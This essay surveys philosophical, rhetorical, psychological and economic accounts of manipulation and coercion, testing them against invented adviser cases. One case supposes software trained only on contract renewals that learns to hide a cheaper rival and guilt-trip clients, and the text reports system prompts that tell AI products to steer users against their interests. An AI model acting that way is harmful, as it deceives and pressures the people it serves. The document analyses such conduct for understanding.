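# Defining and Identifying Manipulation, Coercion and Controlling Influence

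## Kinds of influence and the cases a definition must sort

Manipulation is a kind of influence, an attempt by one party (the influencer) to change what another (the target) believes, feels or does. People generally distinguish it from rational persuasion, in which the influencer gives the target reasons and evidence to weigh, and from coercion, in which the influencer gets the target to act by a threat that makes the alternatives unacceptable. Beyond that, there is little agreement about what manipulation is or where it begins. The word "persuasion" alone does not help to draw the line, because it can mean any attempt to change belief or behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts emotional appeals and appeals to authority as persuasion, along with rational argument.

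Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) dates the first recorded English use of "manipulation" for the psychological control of other people to 1828, and the first philosophical papers on its meaning to the 1970s. Interest grew in the 2000s with Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudges", which are subtle, non-coercive ways of steering people towards better choices, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Defining manipulation also matters in medicine. As Robert Noggle explains in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes a patient's consent invalid, but they agree far less about how to tell whether a doctor has manipulated anyone.

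### Irving and Tonya

Noggle begins with an example in which Tonya plans to do Y and Irving wants her to do X. Irving has failed to persuade her with reasons, and he is unwilling to use force or coercion. He could instead charm Tonya until she wants to please him. He could exaggerate the advantages of X and play down those of Y, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or put her in a mood that makes X seem more appropriate than it is. He could convince her that her friends will scorn her for doing Y (peer pressure), or make her feel bad about herself and present Y as confirmation of that feeling (negging). He could nag. He could make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or let her see that he will sulk or end the friendship if she does Y (emotional blackmail). Or he could find something about Y that frightens her and heighten her fear of it.

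Noggle thinks each of these ten tactics could reasonably be called "manipulation", though he allows for doubt about borderline cases. For example, if Y is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving does not manipulate Tonya by making her feel guilty for wanting it.

It is hard to say what the ten have in common. Exaggeration works by giving Tonya a false picture of her options, but nagging can leave that picture accurate and just make it tiresome to hold out. Someone whose confidence is slowly being worn away may not notice, whereas sulking is obvious. Charm is pleasant, unlike guilt. Cohen's longer list, which includes leading questions, flattery, ambiguous language and even ignoring someone, makes a common feature even harder to find. Yet people recognise manipulation easily. Cohen recalls that Joel Rudinow, in one of the first philosophical papers on the subject (1978), remarked that everyone he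 spoke to knew at once what he meant by manipulation and had examples ready.

AI researchers ran into the same difficulty early. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on the risks of AI systems that communicate in ordinary language, lists negging and playing on fears among the things such a system might do to a person. It also acknowledges that there is no widely agreed theory of what manipulation is.

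Defining manipulation as whatever lies between rational persuasion and coercion makes the category too broad. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview, for example, is trying to influence the interviewer. This is hardly rational persuasion, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what the candidate is like, and it involves no threat. Yet few people would call it manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, draws the same conclusion about the popular picture of a continuum from rational persuasion to coercion. He imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells the user to be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. Deciding whether the assistant is manipulating the user requires a criterion, which a position on the continuum does not supply.

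### Two questions, and why they interfere with each other

Noggle separates two questions that a theory of manipulation should answer. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

A second version of the story shows why it helps to keep the two questions apart. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who needs to find it before it explodes. He plays on her emotions and she tells him where it is. Many people would say that Irving manipulated Tonya, which answers the identification question, and that he was right to do so, which answers the evaluation question. Someone could accept either judgement while rejecting the other.

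The answers still constrain each other. Suppose a theorist defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also claims that manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences. Then nobody may ever influence anyone except by rational persuasion or, oddly, by coercion if it is permissible on other grounds. Noggle points out that few would accept a ban on all other forms of influence. To avoid it, the theorist must revise either the definition or the moral claim.

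In ordinary usage, "manipulation" is normally a criticism. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes a disagreement over how a definition should handle this. Some theorists, including Marcia Baron, think a good definition has to explain the common disapproval of manipulation. Others, such as Allen Wood, prefer a purely descriptive term and a separate moral analysis. The choice affects which examples count against a definition. On the first approach, the interview clothes are a serious problem for any definition that includes them, because there is nothing in them to disapprove of. On the second, a theorist can accept that the candidate harmlessly manipulates the interviewer. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the theorist still has to explain what separates harmless manipulation from the rest.

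### How to test a definition

Philosophers traditionally look for necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for manipulation if every case of manipulation meets it. It is sufficient if everything that meets it is a case of manipulation. A definition whose conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient covers every case of manipulation and nothing else.

A definition of manipulation can therefore be too narrow or too broad, and a counterexample can expose either error. Suppose manipulation is defined as influence by deception. A child who nags his parents for an ice cream hides nothing and may say nothing false, so if nagging is manipulation, deception is not necessary and the definition is too narrow. Defining manipulation as influence by anything other than reasons would include the interview candidate. If the candidate is not manipulating anyone, that condition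 is not sufficient and the definition is too broad.

Defenders of a definition can challenge the "if" in both arguments. They can deny that nagging is manipulation. They can also widen the definition, say to "deception or pressure", but then they must explain why one word should cover two such different things. Or they can conclude that the word does cover two different things and has no single definition. Noggle accepts that a good theory may change people's minds about some of the examples they started with, but how many it can overturn and still be a theory of manipulation is a matter of judgement.

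Rudinow's best-known example challenges this. A man called Smith asks to stay at a psychiatric clinic. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened and Smith does not need the place. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, having "talked him down", and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. The officer admits him. Smith seems to have manipulated both the police and the officer, but in different ways. The police now falsely believe that he is a suicide risk, while the officer is not fooled but has run out of options. Noggle calls the first kind of manipulation psychological and the second situational. He counts some familiar political tactics as situational, such as attaching an amendment that makes a bill so unappealing that its own supporters vote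 it down. A definition that refers only to what happens in the target's mind covers the police but not the officer. Its defender has to say either that Smith did not manipulate the officer or that he did so in a separate sense of the word.

Cohen argues that a definition can have counterexamples, and so fall short of necessary and sufficient conditions, without being refuted, since we should expect some vagueness in any account of social life. Klenk distinguishes a narrow criterion, on which a definition is appropriate if it captures all and only the cases of manipulation, from a broad one, on which the moral and practical effects of adopting it also matter. An engineer who thinks of manipulation as hidden influence will look for different faults in a product from one who thinks of it as social pressure, and the two will probably build different products. *Alignment of Language Agents* adopts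 a very inclusive definition, on the reasoning that a system designed to avoid more things will be safer. Klenk objects that designers who follow it may have to guard against influence that nobody should mind. He leaves open how far such practical considerations should outweigh accuracy, which seems right, because the answer probably depends on whether the definition is for a philosophy paper, a statute or a software test.

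### Everyday and global manipulation

The word has another use in philosophy, with much more lurid examples. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes Beth, a talented student with hobbies and friends, whose professor wants her to do nothing but study. Like Irving, the professor first tries to convince her and fails. He then has neuroscientists secretly "brainwash" her so that she cares more about school and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on the camping trip she had planned, and after weighing the reasons for each, she studies.

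*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes a harsher case, taken from the philosopher Alfred Mele. While a very gentle woman called Sally sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants those of a killer, leaving her memory intact. She wakes with a desire to kill her neighbour, reflects on it, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him.

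These are cases of global manipulation: someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, usually by means that do not exist. Philosophers use them in an argument about free will, which De Marco and Cyr set out in steps:

1. The manipulated person is neither free nor responsible for what she does.
2. In the respects that matter for freedom and responsibility, she is no different from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, meaning one where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.
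3. So ordinary people in a deterministic universe are neither free nor responsible for what they do.

Those who think free will is compatible with determinism have to reject one of the first two steps. Some argue that Sally is responsible, while others look for a relevant difference between her and everyone else.

Irving's tactics differ greatly from this. He works on one decision, uses means available to anybody, and leaves most of Tonya's mind unchanged. The two discussions also focus on different people. The free will debate is about whether Sally is responsible for the killing, and it may not even require a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe a variant in which a freak electromagnetic storm makes the same change to a woman called Natalie, and many who excuse Sally will also excuse Natalie. People who complain about everyday manipulation are usually complaining about the manipulator,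 in this case Irving. Noggle asks whether Irving's tactics might do on a small scale what reprogramming does on a large one, and so leave Tonya slightly less free, but he finds that few philosophers have examined this.

### The adviser cases

Definitions of manipulation are easiest to compare when applied to the same examples. The seven examples below are invented. In each, a client is deciding whether to renew her contract with an adviser, and the adviser, or in the last case the software that replaced him, aims to get her to renew.

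- **A.** He gives her accurate reasons for staying.
- **B.** He says only true things, but leaves out that there is a cheaper rival.
- **C.** He openly makes her feel guilty about leaving.
- **D.** He calls her every day until she gives in.
- **E.** He threatens to reveal a secret of hers if she leaves.
- **F.** Over two years he cuts her off from her family's advice and monitors her spending.
- **G.** Software trained only to raise renewals produces the conduct of B and C. It leaves out the cheaper rival and openly makes the client feel guilty, though nobody told it to do either.

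Some of these cases resemble Irving's tactics. C is a guilt trip and D is nagging. B resembles his exaggerations, except that everything the adviser says is true. No list of reasons is complete, so A also involves omissions, and a definition that separates it from B must specify which omissions matter. The client cannot see what is missing in B but can see what the adviser is doing in C. Refusing has unwelcome consequences for her in both D and E, though more phone calls are very different from the exposure of a secret. F may contain no single act as striking as the threat in E, so a definition applied to one remark at a time could miss it. F is also the longest of the cases, but it is not global manipulation of the kind that happens to Sally, because the adviser implants nothing.

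The descriptions leave open whether the client is better off staying. The rival in B, for example, might be cheaper but worse. Varying the outcome while keeping the adviser's conduct the same can therefore show whether a definition depends on how he influences her or on how things turn out for her.

Case G requires a few technical terms. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text, mostly by predicting the next word, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) explains. Its training is the whole process that adjusts the program's internal numbers. This process starts with that text and continues with methods such as reinforcement learning, which Bengio and colleagues define as developers rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a product's developer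 writes and the model receives before the user's first message. The user normally cannot see it.

A company could get the behaviour in case G by asking for it in the system prompt. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined system prompts from 88 commercial AI products and found that roughly 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. One instruction was to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking". Such instructions are not typical, however. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, found that most of their text is operational detail.

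Case G takes the other route, through training. The developer rewards only renewals, so training keeps whatever raises them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle describes a similar but simpler program that tests different content, notifications and layouts on a digital platform's users and keeps the ones that increase some target behaviour, such as buying a product. The program could easily end up with features that people would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them on purpose. In case G, no human chose the omission or the appeal to guilt, and the description leaves open whether the influencer is the company, its engineers or the software.

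## Older theories of persuasion and rational argument

People have studied persuasion since ancient Greece, long before the philosophical debate about manipulation began. The older theories are mostly about what makes a message convincing or an argument fair. They help with the adviser cases, though neither question is quite the same as whether the adviser has manipulated his client.

### Character, emotion and argument

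Plato was suspicious of rhetoric, the art of public speaking. In his dialogue *Gorgias* he compared it to cookery and contrasted it with philosophical discussion, which aims at the truth. His student Aristotle thought honest people needed rhetoric too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* explains, he doubted that even an expert could teach a large and partly hostile audience. Also, many questions that courts and assemblies face cannot be answered with certainty.

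Aristotle's *Rhetoric* distinguishes three means of persuasion that a speaker can build into a speech. The first is the speaker's character, since we more readily believe people who seem to have good sense, good morals and goodwill towards us. The second is the listeners' emotions, because people judge differently when they are friendly than when they are hostile. The third is the argument itself, which starts from things the audience already accepts and shows that something else follows.

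All three belong to the art of rhetoric, which can serve bad ends. Aristotle replies that the same is true of strength, health and wealth. On his view, a sophist, or dishonest arguer, differs from an honest one in moral purpose, not skill. If so, we cannot identify who is being dishonest from a list of techniques.

Aristotle places one restriction on technique. Stirring up a judge's anger, envy or pity, he writes, is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he approves of courts that forbid speakers to wander from the subject. This is puzzling, because in the next chapter he accepts emotion as one of the three means of persuasion. Some scholars concluded that the two chapters had different authors or came from different periods of his life. Others think he was objecting only to ready-made emotional appeals that had nothing to do with the case. On this reading, a speaker can arouse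 emotion and still keep to the subject. For example, Aristotle considers anger a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker can make jurors angry by showing that the defendant delivered such a slight.

The distinction is useful for case C, in which the adviser openly makes his client feel guilty about leaving. If she had promised to stay for another year in return for a discount, reminding her of the promise might make her feel guilty, but it would also be relevant. If he talks instead about how hurt he will be, the guilt has little to do with whether the contract is worth renewing. But her decision, unlike a trial, has no fixed question. She may reasonably care about his feelings, and then it is no longer obvious what is off the subject.

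### Rules for a fair argument

Fallacy theorists try to say more exactly what is wrong with bad arguments. Hansen (2024) notes in *Fallacies* that people often use "fallacy" for any false but popular belief, whereas most specialists mean a deceptively bad argument. A fallacy in the specialists' sense is close to manipulation because it can persuade someone by looking like a good reason.

Pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed from the 1980s, treats an argument as a discussion between two people trying to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. It widens the idea of a fallacy to include any move that breaks one of ten rules for such a discussion. The rules forbid, among other things, preventing the other person from stating or questioning a view, refusing to defend one's own view, attacking a view that nobody put forward, and using irrelevant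 or invalid arguments.

This separates moves that older lists put under one name. If the adviser says, "Take it from me, you should renew," he is offering a personal guarantee instead of a defence, which breaks the rule that people must defend their views when asked. If he agrees to defend his view but only lists his qualifications, he breaks the rule on relevance. If he cites an authority who knows nothing about such contracts, he is misusing a legitimate kind of argument. Citing a real expert accurately may break no rule.

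Between 1996 and 2008, researchers in this school tested whether ordinary people shared these standards. They wrote short dialogues containing 24 types of fallacy, along with similar dialogues that broke no rule, and asked people to rate how reasonable the contributions were on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was below the midpoint for every fallacy except one, in which a speaker answers criticism by accusing the critic of the same fault. But these examples were deliberately clear, and in later experiments people found a threat more reasonable when it looked like well-meant advice. The ratings also don't show whether an argument would change people's minds.

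The textbook chapter *Fallacies (1)* lists putting pressure on an opponent as a breach of the opponent's freedom to speak. So in case E, the adviser's threat to reveal his client's secret is a fallacy if he uses it to stop her arguing. If he lets her argue freely and threatens her only over the renewal, it is less clear that he has broken a rule of discussion, though he has plainly done something worse. In case F, where the adviser isolates his client over two years, there may be no disputed claim for the rules to apply to.

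Case B, where the adviser leaves out the cheaper rival, is difficult for a different reason. None of the ten rules plainly requires him to volunteer evidence against his own view. Under these rules, it is up to the other party to raise doubts. He would break them if she asked about rivals and he refused to answer, but she does not know there is anything to ask about.

### Speech aimed at understanding and speech aimed at success

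The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) paid more attention to what the speaker is trying to do. His *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) began his mature work, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*. Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding that each can freely accept, from strategic action, in which a person tries to get a result from someone else. An introduction to Habermas from Tufts University gives threats and payments as examples of strategic action.

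Strategic action can be open or concealed. A summary by ATLAS.ti, a research software company, describes the concealed kind as pretending to seek understanding while pursuing one's own goal. This is manipulation if the speaker knows about the pretence, and "distorted communication" if the speaker is also deceived.

The adviser in case B fits the description of manipulation well if he presents himself as helping the client to decide. The threat in case E is open strategic action. The guilt trip in C and the daily calls in D seem to be the same, so anyone who considers guilt trips and nagging manipulative will find this category of manipulation too narrow.

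Case A is harder to classify because the adviser gives accurate reasons but also wants a renewal. Whether he is acting strategically depends on what he would do if the reasons favoured leaving, and we cannot tell that from what he says. Such mixed motives are normal in politics, where a candidate can sincerely offer good reasons and also want very much to win. A division based on the speaker's orientation needs some way to classify them.

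### What changes minds

Psychologists who study persuasion usually ask what works and set aside whether it is fair. The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, is one of the most influential accounts. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about a message's content. When people are willing and able to do this, they take the "central route" and give considerable weight to the quality of the arguments. Otherwise, they tend to take the "peripheral route" and rely on simpler cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

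In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. Some students heard that it could start the next year, and others that it was ten years away. All the students then heard either strong or weak arguments for the exam, which the researchers attributed to an expert commission or a high-school class. The students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. The others, who had less reason to care, responded mainly to the supposed source.

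The distinction between the central and peripheral routes does not match the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Someone who has no time to study a question may be right to take the peripheral route and trust an expert. Careful thought offers little protection in case B, because the client can examine every argument she hears and still not learn about the rival. Petty and Cacioppo also held that attitudes formed by the central route tend to last longer, so an influencer with a one-sided set of facts might prefer a target who thinks hard about those facts.

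Robert Cialdini, another psychologist, studied persuasion in practice by spending time among salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers. In *Influence* (1984), he grouped their methods under six principles. People tend to return favours, to act consistently with earlier commitments, to do what others are doing ("social proof"), to agree with people they like, to defer to authority, and to want what is scarce. An adviser could use any of these honestly. For example, he could tell a client that most customers renew, which might be both true and worth knowing.

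Cialdini objected to people who fake the evidence behind these shortcuts, for example by inventing a queue of eager customers. This objection is a moral judgement added to the psychology, since the tendency to follow a crowd explains equally why a fake queue works and why a real one does.

Faking may not be the only problem, because social proof can seem manipulative even when the crowd is real. Noggle points out that exploiting people's tendency to do as others do need not involve deception, yet social proof seems to have been manipulative in Nazi Germany and in Jim Jones's People's Temple, the religious group whose members died in a mass murder-suicide in 1978.

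### The prosecutor and the judge

Psychological theories of persuasion often emphasise the shortcuts people take, but economists have a model in which the target takes none. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether one person can still steer another who updates her beliefs perfectly, knows he is trying to steer her, and hears no lies.

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and regards convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one as equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Before any investigation, both put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to question. The judge knows what he has chosen, and the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

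Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can do better with a test that always flags a guilty defendant and flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. Imagine 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. The test flags all 30, plus 3/7 of the 70 innocent people, which is another 30. Half of the 60 people it flags are guilty, so a flag raises the probability of guilt to 0.5 and the judge convicts all 60. (At 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she then does what the prosecutor prefers.) The 40 people the test clears are all innocent.

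| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted. A rational judge's belief may rise or fall after a test, but the average of her possible beliefs, weighted by how often each result occurs, must equal her starting belief. Here that average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If she convicts a share *q* of defendants, and her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 each time, then 0.5*q* cannot exceed 0.3, so *q* cannot exceed 0.6. The judge could protect defendants by requiring a higher probability of guilt. If she convicted only at 0.9, the limit would fall to 0.3/0.9, or one third.

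The prosecutor's test doesn't help the judge by her own standard. She gets 70 verdicts right with it and would get 70 right with no investigation. The test only changes her errors from freeing 30 guilty people to convicting 30 innocent ones.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call this kind of influence over the judge manipulation. They describe a sender acting "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", but in their model this means little more than choosing information in order to change what she does. The prosecutor does not deceive or pressure the judge, and every belief she forms is the correct one given the evidence. If steering someone towards one's own goal were enough for manipulation, the adviser in case A would be guilty of it too. It is wrong for a prosecutor to prefer a test that convicts innocent people, but the fault seems to lie in how he treats the defendants and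 his office. Someone who thinks he owed the judge the most informative test available might still say that he manipulated her.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot conceal or distort a result once he has it. In Case B, however, the adviser already knows about the cheaper rival and conceals it, and the client does not know how he chose what to tell her. If she knew that he had checked his rivals' prices and would mention them only if they were higher than his, she could infer from his silence that they were not. A closer parallel to the prosecutor would be an adviser who commissioned a limited price comparison, explained exactly how he had limited it, and reported whatever it found. A client who renewed after that would have much less reason to complain.

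### Manipulating with good reasons

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that a person can manipulate someone while offering nothing but sound arguments for a conclusion that the person sincerely believes. He imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks that he would be mistaken to draw that conclusion from them, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions, which are meant to be necessary and jointly sufficient:

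1. The persuader aims to convince the other person of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. The persuader knows of something true that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead the other person into rejecting the claim.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

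Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob even if she is right about abortion. Bob presumably agreed to a discussion in which he would hear what mattered to him, and she has decided for him what he can be trusted to think about. His new belief is also fragile, since he may later find the missing facts and have no answer to them. Breakey adds that her strategy fails a "sunlight test", because it would stop working if Bob understood it. The prosecutor's strategy passes that test, which is a good reason to treat the two differently.

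Case B meets the definition only if the adviser believes that renewing is the better choice, perhaps because the rival is cheaper but unreliable. If he doesn't believe this, he is not a rational manipulator in this sense, but Breakey does not suggest that this would excuse him. The client's expectations matter too. People know that salespeople present one side, so their customers have some warning. People expect more from a doctor, or from a close friend who happens to sell cars. The word "adviser" suggests that this client could expect more as well.

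Breakey accepts the objection that all argument is selective and that even the adviser in case A leaves things out. On his account, a persuader can put the strongest points first, or leave something out because time is short or it would be a distraction, without manipulating anyone. Leaving something out is manipulative when the persuader does it to stop the other person reaching what the persuader considers the wrong conclusion. Lack of time becomes a poor excuse in a long conversation or over many conversations.

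The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation answers a similar argument about nudges, that deliberately framing a choice cannot be manipulative because every choice has to be framed somehow. In the entry's example, Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse bumping his rival off the train. Similarly, every speaker leaves things out, but that does not excuse every omission.

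This reply seems successful to me, but it makes manipulation harder to identify. Two advisers could say exactly the same words to the same client, one leaving out the rival to save time and the other to keep her from leaving. On Breakey's account, only the second could be manipulating her, but a transcript would not reveal their motives.

### Two senses of "persuasion"

Part of the disagreement about these cases is over what "persuasion" means. Many philosophers contrast manipulation with persuasion, by which they usually mean rational persuasion. Noggle, for instance, starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do, and treats persuasion, manipulation, coercion and physical force as different forms of power. If "persuaded" means rationally persuaded, saying that the adviser persuaded his client partly defends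 him.

Others use "persuasion" for the result. Breakey discusses the argumentation theorists Ana Nettel and Georges Roque, who hold that argument and manipulation can both produce persuasion, but that argument does so with the other person's acceptance. The psychologists use the word similarly, counting a change of attitude as persuasion whichever route led to it.

Much AI research follows this broader usage and treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Tadepalli connects Kamenica and Gentzkow's model with "the perils of persuasive AI", a phrase that would be odd if "persuasive" meant only giving people good reasons.

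So a philosopher who denies that manipulation is persuasion and an AI researcher who calls it a kind of persuasion may disagree only about the word. This difference in usage matters more when someone measures persuasion by its results. If the advisers in cases A and B both win a renewal, they are equally successful when measured by renewals.

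## Coercion: threats, offers and baselines

The adviser in case E also wants a renewal, and he threatens to reveal his client's secret if she leaves. Most people would call this coercion. Explaining why is harder, because a large enough discount could give her just as strong an incentive to stay.

Philosophers relied on the idea of coercion for centuries, mostly when writing about the state's power to punish. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, they paid little sustained attention to what coercion is until Robert Nozick's 1969 essay, which shaped nearly all the later debate.

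### Nozick's conditions

Nozick asks when one person coerces another into not doing something. A course handout on his essay, *Coercion* (2026), lists the seven conditions he reached by revising an earlier proposal from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. Applied to case E, the adviser coerces his client into not leaving if and only if:

1. He threatens to bring about some consequence if she leaves, and knows that he is threatening this.
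2. The threatened consequence makes leaving substantially less attractive to her than it was before.
3. Part of his reason for deciding on that consequence is that it makes leaving worse for her.
4. She does not leave.
5. Part of her reason for not leaving is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. She knows that he has threatened her.
7. She believes that leaving and suffering the consequence would be worse for her than staying and avoiding it.

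Several of these conditions deal with counterexamples. If the client stays only because she pities a man desperate enough to threaten her, he has not coerced her, since avoiding exposure is not part of her reason for staying. The target must also recognise the threat. If someone hears "One more step, and you are dead!" and stops because she takes it as a warning about a loose rock overhead, she has not been coerced. In another of Nozick's examples, a man tells a talkative companion that he will turn off his hearing aid if he hears another word. The companion now has no reason to keep talking, but he would not suffer if he did, and Nozick does not count this as coercion.

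The condition about the adviser's reasons separates threats from warnings. A teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail may hope to frighten him into working, but she would fail him for bad work anyway and has not chosen that outcome to make laziness less attractive. Similarly, if professional rules required the adviser to pass the client's file, including her secret, to his replacement, telling her so could be a warning, even if he hoped it would persuade her to stay.

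Nozick makes success part of the definition by requiring that the client does not leave. If she defies the adviser, he has only attempted coercion. Kiener reports in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most theorists agree. The objection is that whether she defies him may depend only on her mood that day, while his conduct is the same either way. Grant Lamond therefore distinguishes coercion, which succeeds, from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt. The question of whether her renewal is binding arises only if she renews, but we can ask whether the adviser acted wrongly even if she leaves.

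### The same incentive from a threat or an offer

Nozick's conditions all depend on the word "threat", and the strength of an incentive does not tell us whether it comes from one. Suppose leaving is worth 10 to the client and staying is worth 4, so she would normally leave. The adviser could change her mind in several ways:

| Proposal | Value of leaving | Value of staying | Advantage of staying |
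|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Threat costing her 20 if she leaves | −10 | 4 | 14 |
| Bonus of 20 if she stays | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Threat costing 10, plus a bonus of 10 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

All three proposals make staying better for her by 14, so we cannot tell blackmail from a generous discount from that gap alone.

The usual way to distinguish a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with a baseline, the situation the target would otherwise be in. Under the method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposal is a threat if the proposer's less welcome response, of the two possible, would leave the target worse off than the baseline. A blackmailer is making a threat because his less welcome response is to expose the target, who would otherwise not be exposed. An adviser who says he will pay a bonus is making an offer because his less welcome response is to pay nothing,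 which is what the target would have received anyway.

Philosophers call the mixed proposal in the last row a "throffer". If the client accepts it, she ends up with 14, which is more than the 10 she could have had before the adviser spoke. It still counts as a threat under this method because refusing it would leave her with 0, so a person can give in to a threat and end up better off than before.

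### What normally happens and what ought to happen

In the table, the baseline is the client's position before the proposal. Nozick describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean either what we predict or what we think people owe one another. The two usually coincide. For example, we don't predict that a stranger will shoot us for keeping our wallet, and we also think strangers owe it to us not to.

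The normal and moral baselines give different answers in Nozick's slave case. An owner beats a slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some service. The proposal is an offer relative to what normally happens, since the slave can only gain by it, but a threat relative to what morality requires, because nobody should be beating or owning him. Most people would say that the owner coerces him.

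In another of Nozick's examples, a man comes across someone drowning and will save her only if she pays. On a purely predictive baseline, he is threatening to withhold help she could expect if people there routinely rescue swimmers for free, but he is making an offer if they routinely let swimmers drown. This has the odd result that a cruel practice stops involving threats once it becomes common enough.

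A moral baseline avoids this but requires a moral judgement. If the rescue is easy and the man has a duty to rescue her for free, he is threatening to let her drown. If the rescue would endanger his own life, he may be entitled to ask for something in return, and then his proposal looks more like an offer. People who disagree about his duty will also disagree about whether he has threatened her.

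Nozick answers that when the two baselines diverge, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the baseline without beatings, so the owner is threatening him. Michael Gorr objects that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines agree. But if preferences always decided the baseline, many ordinary proposals would count as coercive. Most workers would like to be paid for doing nothing, so an employer who says he will fire people who don't work would be coercing them.

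Harry Frankfurt objected to the predictive baseline for a different reason. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), explains that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they were, but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with how things would stand without the proposer. This seems to give the right answer for the slave, whom nobody would beat if there were no owner. But it implies that the drowning swimmer receives an offer even from a man who could save her without any sacrifice.

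David Zimmerman looks instead at whether the proposer is keeping the target from something better. He imagines an employer who offers a destitute islander a job for a pittance while stopping anyone from building a boat to leave. The islander is better off with the job than without it, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because she would do better if the employer stopped interfering. One reply is that the employer coerces her by stopping the boats from being built, and then exploits her with the offer.

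### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer developed the most influential theory with a moral baseline in his book *Coercion* (1987), drawing on American legal reasoning about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and medical consent. On his view, a proposal coerces someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The proposer indicates that, if she refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, typically by violating her rights.
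2. She has no reasonable choice but to give in.

The requirement about reasonable choice excludes threats that are wrongful but minor. In the example above, suppose a threat lowered the value of leaving by 7, to 3. The client would then stay, because staying is worth 4, but leaving would be only one point worse, so she would still have a reasonable choice.

Whether it is reasonable to give in also depends on the demand. Kiener takes the requirement to be that the victim is morally entitled to give in. A threat to cut off someone's arm might entitle him to damage a car, but a threat to trample his flowers could not entitle him to kill. The adviser in case E demands only a renewal, which the client could justifiably grant under much less pressure. Still, we would need to know how damaging the secret is and whether she could disclose it herself or get help from the police.

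The main objection to this test is that some coercion is justified. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce a gunman just as a robber coerces a victim, but the officer may be threatening nothing wrongful. Critics also call the test circular. If we must establish that a threat is wrongful before calling it coercive, we cannot explain why it is wrongful by saying that it is coercive.

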